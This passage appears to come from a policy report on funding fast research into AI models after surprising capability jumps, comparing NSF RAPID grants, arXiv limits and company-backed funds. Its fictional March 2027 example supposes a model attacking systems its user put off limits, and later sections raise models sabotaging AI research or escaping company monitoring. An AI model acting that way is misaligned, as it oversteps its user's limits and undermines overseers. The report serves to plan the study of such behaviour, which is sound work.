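The second team would need to study only the 125 behaviours that passed the first test, adding an eighth to the number of studies. It would also wrongly reject 16 real behaviours, which matters if any of them is dangerous.

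In the RECOVERY trial, two statisticians independently programmed every analysis and compared their results before each meeting, with about 48 hours between the final data and the meeting. For an AI study, a second analyst could recheck the saved answers in a day or two. That would catch mistakes in the code but not a badly worded prompt, so a second team that writes its own prompts would provide a better test. Both teams can still be wrong in the same way if they share a mistaken idea of what the test measures.

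A funder could reserve 20% of each fast grant for a second team to repeat the study, and pay that team only if the first finds something worth checking. The second team should agree to the work in advance, because finding one after the first result may take longer than repeating the study.

### Publishing before review

Many AI researchers post their results on arXiv, a free preprint server whose volunteer moderators check papers only lightly. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, partly because AI tools make papers quicker to write.

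The limit did not immediately reduce the total number of submissions. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, 4% more than in September. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper rather than to every author, so large groups can take turns submitting. Five colleagues could post ten papers a month between them.

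An independent researcher who has already posted two papers when a surprising model appears early in the month may have to wait several weeks or publish elsewhere. Avasthi (2026) objects that the two-paper limit makes the pace of science depend on how much time volunteer moderators have, and notes that rejected papers count towards it. Researchers may also save their two submissions for striking results, making tests that found nothing even less likely to be reported. But the limit encourages people to combine several small tests into one useful paper. It also doesn't delay preregistered plans, which researchers can post on a separate registry.

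Peer review would not remove the risks of quick release. The *Lancet* study of hydroxychloroquine passed peer review, but three of its four authors retracted it two weeks after publication, when the company that supplied the data refused to let independent reviewers examine the full set. A preprint with complete records would have been easier to check. For a study of an AI model, those records are the prompts, the answers and the code, and sharing them takes a day at most unless they contain something dangerous.

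An early result can also disrupt the work that would have tested it, as the *Lancet* study nearly did to RECOVERY. If a preprint reports that a new model deceives its users, the developer may quickly change the model, which could protect people but make the experiment impossible to repeat. If the behaviour poses no immediate danger, the second team could repeat the experiment before the preprint appears. Otherwise, the first team should warn the developer at once and save as many complete runs as it can.

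## Running fast grants alongside ordinary grants

A funder can make fast and ordinary grants from the same budget. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has done so since 1990, and many of its rules would suit AI safety research with little change. A few would not, because they only work if the subject of the research stays much the same for a year.

### Staff review at the National Science Foundation

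NSF's fast grant is the Rapid Response Research award, known as RAPID. *Chapter II* of NSF's guide for applicants sets out the procedure. Researchers first send an outline to a programme officer, a member of staff who manages funding in one field. If the officer approves it, the researchers submit a project description of at most five pages and explain why the work is urgent. Staff review the proposal themselves and can choose to consult outside referees. The grant lasts up to a year, and any renewal needs full outside review.

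In December 2025, NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) raised the maximum RAPID grant from $200,000 to $300,000. The same notice requires only two reviewers for an ordinary proposal, one of whom can work for NSF, so the two routes may differ less in practice than one would expect from their names.

NSF restricts RAPID to work that depends on data, facilities or equipment that may soon become unavailable. It excludes projects that would collect only data that will still be available later, and projects prompted by events that surprised researchers only because they didn't know the schedule. Both exclusions would be useful in AI. A study of a model with public weights can often wait for an ordinary grant because anyone can keep a copy, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model at any time. A release that a company announced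 months earlier is not an emergency, though a result from it may be.

In 2023 NSF's *Rapidly Accelerating Research on Artificial Intelligence in K-12 Education* invited one-page outlines at any time for RAPID projects of up to $200,000. Because the technology was changing quickly, applicants had to say how they would keep the research within reasonable limits. They also had to post a public briefing paper 12 months after the award. That deadline would be too late for most urgent questions about a particular model, since a company that replaces its model every 120 days would be on its fourth by then.

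There is fairly good evidence that staff review is fast. IFP's *How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023), from a think tank that favours more flexible science funding, reports that NSF made over 800 pandemic grants worth $140 million in 2020, nearly all after internal review. RAPID grants and a similar scheme for exploratory research usually reach researchers in less than a month, whereas a typical federal grant takes 9 to 12 months to review. NSF's pandemic grantmaking peaked in May, a month after its call, while that of the much larger NIH peaked in September.

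Outside review can also be quick. One NIH programme for COVID-19 tests used outside reviewers and took 35 days on average to fund successful applicants. But some of those reviewers worked 40 hours a week for little or no pay, which few people would do several times a year.

It is less clear whether quick review lowers quality. IFP names several successes, including the Johns Hopkins COVID-19 dashboard, but accepts that they don't settle the question. *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants* (Zhuang and Acuna, 2019) found that RAPID grants made between 2008 and 2016 were less novel than ordinary NSF grants but led to more citations. The extra citations may only reflect how little else there is to cite when the first papers on a disaster appear. Digital Promise's *Insights from NSF-Funded Research During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) collects lessons and recommendations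 from 72 awards but doesn't assess whether quick funding helped the researchers.

RAPID's predecessor, Small Grants for Exploratory Research, made 4,972 awards over 16 years and has had a fuller evaluation. Wagner and Alexander studied it in *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (2013), the source of the earlier figure that one small grant in ten produced transformative results. They had no control group, and they left out grants made for urgent reasons, which they thought needed a different kind of evaluation. The figure is therefore encouraging for exploratory research but only indirect evidence about urgent research.

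### Seed money at Johns Hopkins

In March 2020 Johns Hopkins University put $6.4 million into its own COVID-19 research programme. Messersmith, Stoddart-Osumah and colleagues (2020), who include the programme's managers, report that it funded 29 projects, generally planned to last four to six months. The university could start quickly because it reused the procedures of two internal grant schemes it already ran. Within six months, the teams had raised $59 million from 12 outside sponsors, which the managers call a 10:1 return on the $6.1 million they had distributed.

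The comparison doesn't show that the seed money caused the later grants. The university chose project leaders for their expertise and experience, and such people are the most likely to win outside money anyway. Governments were also spending heavily on COVID-19 research that year, and university staff helped the teams write their applications. If the same teams would have raised $50 million without the programme, it added $9 million, and the return falls from about 10:1 to 1.5:1. The account doesn't break down the $59 million by project, so one or two very large awards could make up most of it.

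As with Fast Grants, comparing the funded teams with similar teams that did not get the money would be better evidence. Even then, outside funding measures how much other funders liked the work, and a quick check of an AI model may be valuable without leading to another grant.

The managers are more convincing about what went wrong. Teams struggled to find staff, especially coordinators for clinical studies, and some projects waited for overloaded review boards. The university added triage to speed up urgent requests, but this only created another step. An AI safety funder could make the same mistake by having one committee decide which applications are urgent before another decides which to fund.

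### One call for many sizes of grant

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) covered everything from credits for running AI models to the founding of new research organisations. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Every applicant began with a 300-word expression of interest and could expect a reply within two weeks. Those who passed sent a full proposal, and the funder aimed to decide roughly two months later.

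After the shared first step, the amount of checking depended on the request. A small grant might need only a short video call, and the funder expected to speed up some decisions on model credits and other research expenses. New organisations faced more checks and had to meet a higher standard. This is a sensible way to combine the two tracks, because applicants don't have to guess which fund suits them and staff don't spend weeks on a request for credits.

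The call would be awkward to use in an emergency. Its grants typically started at $50,000, well above the size of a micro-grant. It also closed on 15 April 2025, and although the form stayed open for another three months, late applicants faced a higher bar and slower replies. A researcher surprised by a model that May would have applied after most of the staff had moved on to other stages of the project.

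### The mathematics fund

In October 2026, a surprising rise in AI's mathematical ability led to a new fund within days. OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October and withdrew three the next day. According to the Chinese news report *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (凤凰网, 2026), all three failed because of a single sign error. About 42% of the main results came with material that lets a computer check the reasoning.

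On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a large funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians adapt. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) links OpenAI's share to a backlash, apparently from mathematicians angry at how AI companies had behaved towards their field.

The pledge came nine days after the manuscripts, but the grants will take longer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that the foundation will choose recipients through a proposal process and support workshops, conferences and other activities. OpenAI had not said when these would begin. The delay probably matters little here, because the manuscripts will still exist next year and mathematicians can check them without the model that wrote them. Delay could matter more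 to an investigator studying a model's behaviour, who usually needs the model itself.

### Deciding that a jump has happened

Someone has to decide when to open the fast track. The developer is often the first to know about an unexpected jump in capability. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the progress of a model it had begun training on 28 August had surprised its own mathematicians. A funder should welcome such reports but not depend on them, since a company may want to exaggerate a model's abilities to customers or play down its dangers to regulators.

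A numerical rule is harder to manipulate. The funder could collect forecasts for several tests every quarter and open the fast track when a model beats a score that forecasters gave only a 5% chance of being exceeded. Suppose companies release eight important models a year and the funder follows five tests. Even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the expected number of alarms is:

8 × 5 × 0.05 = 2 a year

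Requiring the same model to cross the line on at least two of the five tests would cut the rate to about 0.2 alarms a year if the results were independent. A model that does well on one test tends to do well on others, so the true figure might be about 0.4. Forecasters have also usually expected too little progress, which would produce more alarms than in either calculation.

The rule would miss anything the tests don't measure, such as a new way of deceiving users. A panel of three outside experts could cover these cases, and any two of them could declare a jump within a day. Panel members should not be able to apply for the money they release.

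### Tiers and conditions

Three tiers would be enough for most urgent work. The amounts and times below are suggestions. The middle tier is based on the earlier finding that three reviewers and two weeks can be better than one reviewer and five days.

| Tier | Amount | Who decides | Time to answer | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-grant | Up to $20,000 | One member of staff | 3 days | Checking whether the surprising result is real |
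| Exploratory grant | $20,000 to $100,000 | Three reviewers | 14 days | Looking for behaviour worth testing |
| Confirmatory grant | Over $100,000 | Outside referees | About 70 days | Testing one effect stated in advance |

Larger grants can carry more conditions. A micro-grant recipient might post a one-page plan before the first run and share the prompts, answers and code within 30 days. For a confirmatory study, outside referees would review the full plan as part of the application, so the researchers don't have to wait for a second review later. NSF now requires recipients to share the data behind a publication when it appears, unless they justify an exception. An AI funder would need a similar exception for material that could help someone cause harm, and should name a person who can approve it quickly.

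### From a lead to a tested result

RAPID's renewal rule is a useful gate. Staff can approve the first grant on their own judgement, but outside referees have to agree before the researchers receive more. A fund for AI investigations could let a project through to the confirmatory tier when:

- a second team has looked for the effect in situations that the first team did not use
- the researchers can name a result that would prove them wrong
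- a developer, regulator or large user has said what it would do with the answer
- the model, or a successor that may share the flaw, will still be in use when the study ends

Following up only the best exploratory grants saves a lot of money. If a fund makes 20 exploratory grants and each confirmatory study costs $150,000, following up all of them would cost $3 million, while following up the best four would cost $600,000.

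The most striking of 20 results probably overstates the true gap, so the confirmatory study should plan for a smaller one. If the exploratory study found 20% against 10%, for example, the confirmatory study could plan for 15% against 10%, which takes about 690 runs per model instead of 200.

Two-thirds of the researchers who answered Wagner and Alexander's survey had used their first small NSF grant as the basis for an ordinary proposal, or planned to. Of those known to have applied, 73% had won a grant and another 9% were waiting for an answer. That success rate was very high for ordinary proposals. NSF approved 76% of applications for the small grants in 2005, and ordinary proposals succeeded less than a third as often. The early results may have helped researchers win ordinary grants, or researchers may have applied only when those results were good.

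### How much to hold back

NSF allowed its officers to spend up to 5% of their budgets on small exploratory grants, but a 2001 review found that they were spending about 0.6%. NSF later replaced the scheme with RAPID and its exploratory counterpart, and its director urged officers to spend up to 5% on the two together. *A Decade of Small, Fast Grants at the NSF*, by David of the Experiment Foundation, which makes small grants to scientists, shows that officers never reached 3%, even in 2020.

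One reason may be that, in the scheme's early years, each small grant came out of the budget of the programme that made it, as Seiken explains in *NSF Program Attempts To Address Concerns Of Peer Review Critics*. An officer who took a chance on a quick grant therefore had less for ordinary ones. Wagner and Alexander also suspect that NSF did not reward its staff for taking risks. A separate reserve with its own staff would remove the first problem and might help with the second.

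Suppose that responding to a jump costs $400,000, and that jumps occur at random twice a year on average. The chance of more than four in one year is:

1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2 + 2³/6 + 2⁴/24) ≈ 5%

A reserve of $1.6 million would therefore be enough in about 19 years out of 20. For a funder that spends $40 million a year, this is 4% of the budget, and average spending on fast grants would be 2%. Any money left at the end of the year could go to ordinary applications that narrowly missed funding. If the staff know this, they have less reason to spend the reserve on weak projects in December.

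### False alarms

Some alarms will be false. A score may rise because of the software around the model, which caused much of the rise on ARC-AGI-3, or because the test questions had leaked into the training data. The funder can limit the loss by releasing $50,000 for micro-grants at once and the other $350,000 only after someone has checked the result. Two false alarms a year would then cost $100,000 instead of $800,000.

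A fund that never has a false alarm is probably too cautious. In the earlier comparison with a retained team, ten fast grants had a 50% chance of producing a timely answer worth $5 million when researchers could use a public model. Subtracting the $350,000 for the second stage leaves an expected benefit of $2.15 million. Spending $50,000 on a check is then worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds:

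$50,000 ÷ $2.15 million ≈ 2.3%

That threshold is based only on money. Reviewers who drop their other work for a false alarm may be slower to do so again, and journalists may report that a funder has declared an emergency. The funder could reduce both risks by giving the fast track a dull name, such as "accelerated review", and publishing the reason whenever it closes the track early.

### When the companies supply money or access

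In the mathematics fund, OpenAI and Anthropic provide resources while the Simons Foundation oversees the awards. In other calls, too, a funder may also be a subject of the research. The University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* describes a 2026 call for research on the risks of many AI agents interacting, with grants of up to $300,000 or $1 million. Google DeepMind and Google.org are among the funders, and some applicants may well want to study Google's agents.

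An intermediary can stop a company from choosing its own examiners, but the company can still cut off their access. That risk is large for people studying a closed model and small for mathematicians who already have the proof they are checking. Company support can also be hard to value. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's share of the mathematics fund is $5 million, including computing and access to Claude. Credits may cost a company less than their list price, and researchers can't pay salaries with them.

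For small tests, the simplest answer is to refuse the company's help. The 1,380 short runs in an earlier example cost $138, so a funder can pay the public price and let researchers use ordinary accounts. This also makes it harder for the company to notice the test and treat it differently. Refusing help is harder for large investigations, since one like the six-day inquiry at OpenAI can use about $400,000 of computing.

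A funder that accepts company support could insist on certain terms in advance. The company would pay the whole sum before any study began and have no vote on grants. Researchers would keep their access for a fixed period, whatever they found. The company could have ten days before publication to point out dangerous details, but no power to delay it further. Ideally, one company's money would pay mainly for studies of its competitors' models, though the funder would then have to watch for bias against those competitors.

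### A worked timetable

In this fictional example, a company releases a model in March 2027 that is unexpectedly good at breaking into computer systems. Outside researchers want to know whether the model attacks systems its user has put off limits.

| Date | Day | What happens | Money released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | The model scores 80% on a hacking test; forecasters had given a 5% chance of more than 60% | – |
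| 2 March | 1 | Two panel members declare a jump, and the fund opens applications | – |
| 5 March | 4 | Five groups receive $10,000 each and post short plans | $50,000 |
| 12 March | 11 | They find that most of the rise comes from the model itself | – |
| 16 March | 15 | Three reviewers choose four exploratory studies at $70,000 each | $280,000 |
| 6 April | 36 | One study finds attacks on forbidden systems in 20% of 200 runs, against 10% for the previous model | $70,000 for a second team |
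| 20 April | 50 | The second team, using new situations, finds 15% against 10% | – |
| 21 April | 51 | Both teams publish, label their results exploratory and warn the developer; the first applies for a confirmatory grant | – |
| 30 June | 121 | Outside referees approve the plan | $150,000 |
| 1 September | 184 | The confirmatory study reports | – |

The first $400,000 comes from the reserve, and the confirmatory grant from the ordinary budget. Each exploratory grant includes one researcher's salary until the end of June, so the best team doesn't break up while it waits for the referees.

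With only 200 runs per model, the second team's five-point gap could easily be due to chance. The confirmatory study therefore uses 690 situations, which experts write for $100 each, or $69,000 in all. The company has probably replaced the March model by the summer, so the researchers run each situation on the replacement, the March model and its predecessor. At $20 a run, the 2,070 runs cost $41,400, which leaves $39,600 for salaries and an independent check of the analysis. The researchers can make this comparison only if the company keeps the older models available to them, so the funder should ask for that in March.

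The fast track speeds up the first result more than the last. If the same researchers had used only ordinary grants, with 70 days for each decision, they would have had an exploratory result on 31 May and a confirmed one on 11 October. The fast track produces the exploratory result 55 days sooner and the confirmed one 40 days sooner. The gain is smaller for the confirmed result because the second team needs about two weeks, which is probably time well spent.

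### Waiting periods between models

A required pause would give investigators a deadline. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is also trying its own 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

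Neither wait is a delay in releasing a model to the public. Both concern the use of AI to build more powerful AI, so the most urgent questions during the wait would be whether the model might sabotage that work or escape the company's monitoring. If the investigation took as long as the one in the example, and outsiders had access from the first day, these results would arrive in time:

| Result | Day | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
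|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the surprising score | 11 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First exploratory result | 36 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Second team's result | 50 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Confirmatory study | 184 | No | No | No |

Anthropic's 14-day trial is too short for most fast grants. Even a retained team that takes 3 days to start and 21 days to study the model would finish on day 24. The trial may still be long enough to look for a single clear failure if the researchers already have access and a finished plan.

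A confirmatory study could fit within a 90-day wait if the funder changed the last stage. The second team's result comes on day 50, which leaves 40 days. If referees reviewed the plan in 8 days, about as quickly as Royal Society Open Science did during the pandemic, the researchers would have 32 days for the study. They would need the 690 situations by then, so the funder would have to pay experts to write most of them before the model existed.

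How much time outsiders have also depends on when the wait begins. If a 60-day wait starts when the company finishes training the model, and outsiders get access 30 days later, they have 30 days left. A retained team could finish its study with 6 days to spare, but a group that needed 14 days for a funding decision and 21 for the study would finish 5 days late. That group could still meet the deadline if the funder accepted applications as soon as training ended, before outsiders had used the model.
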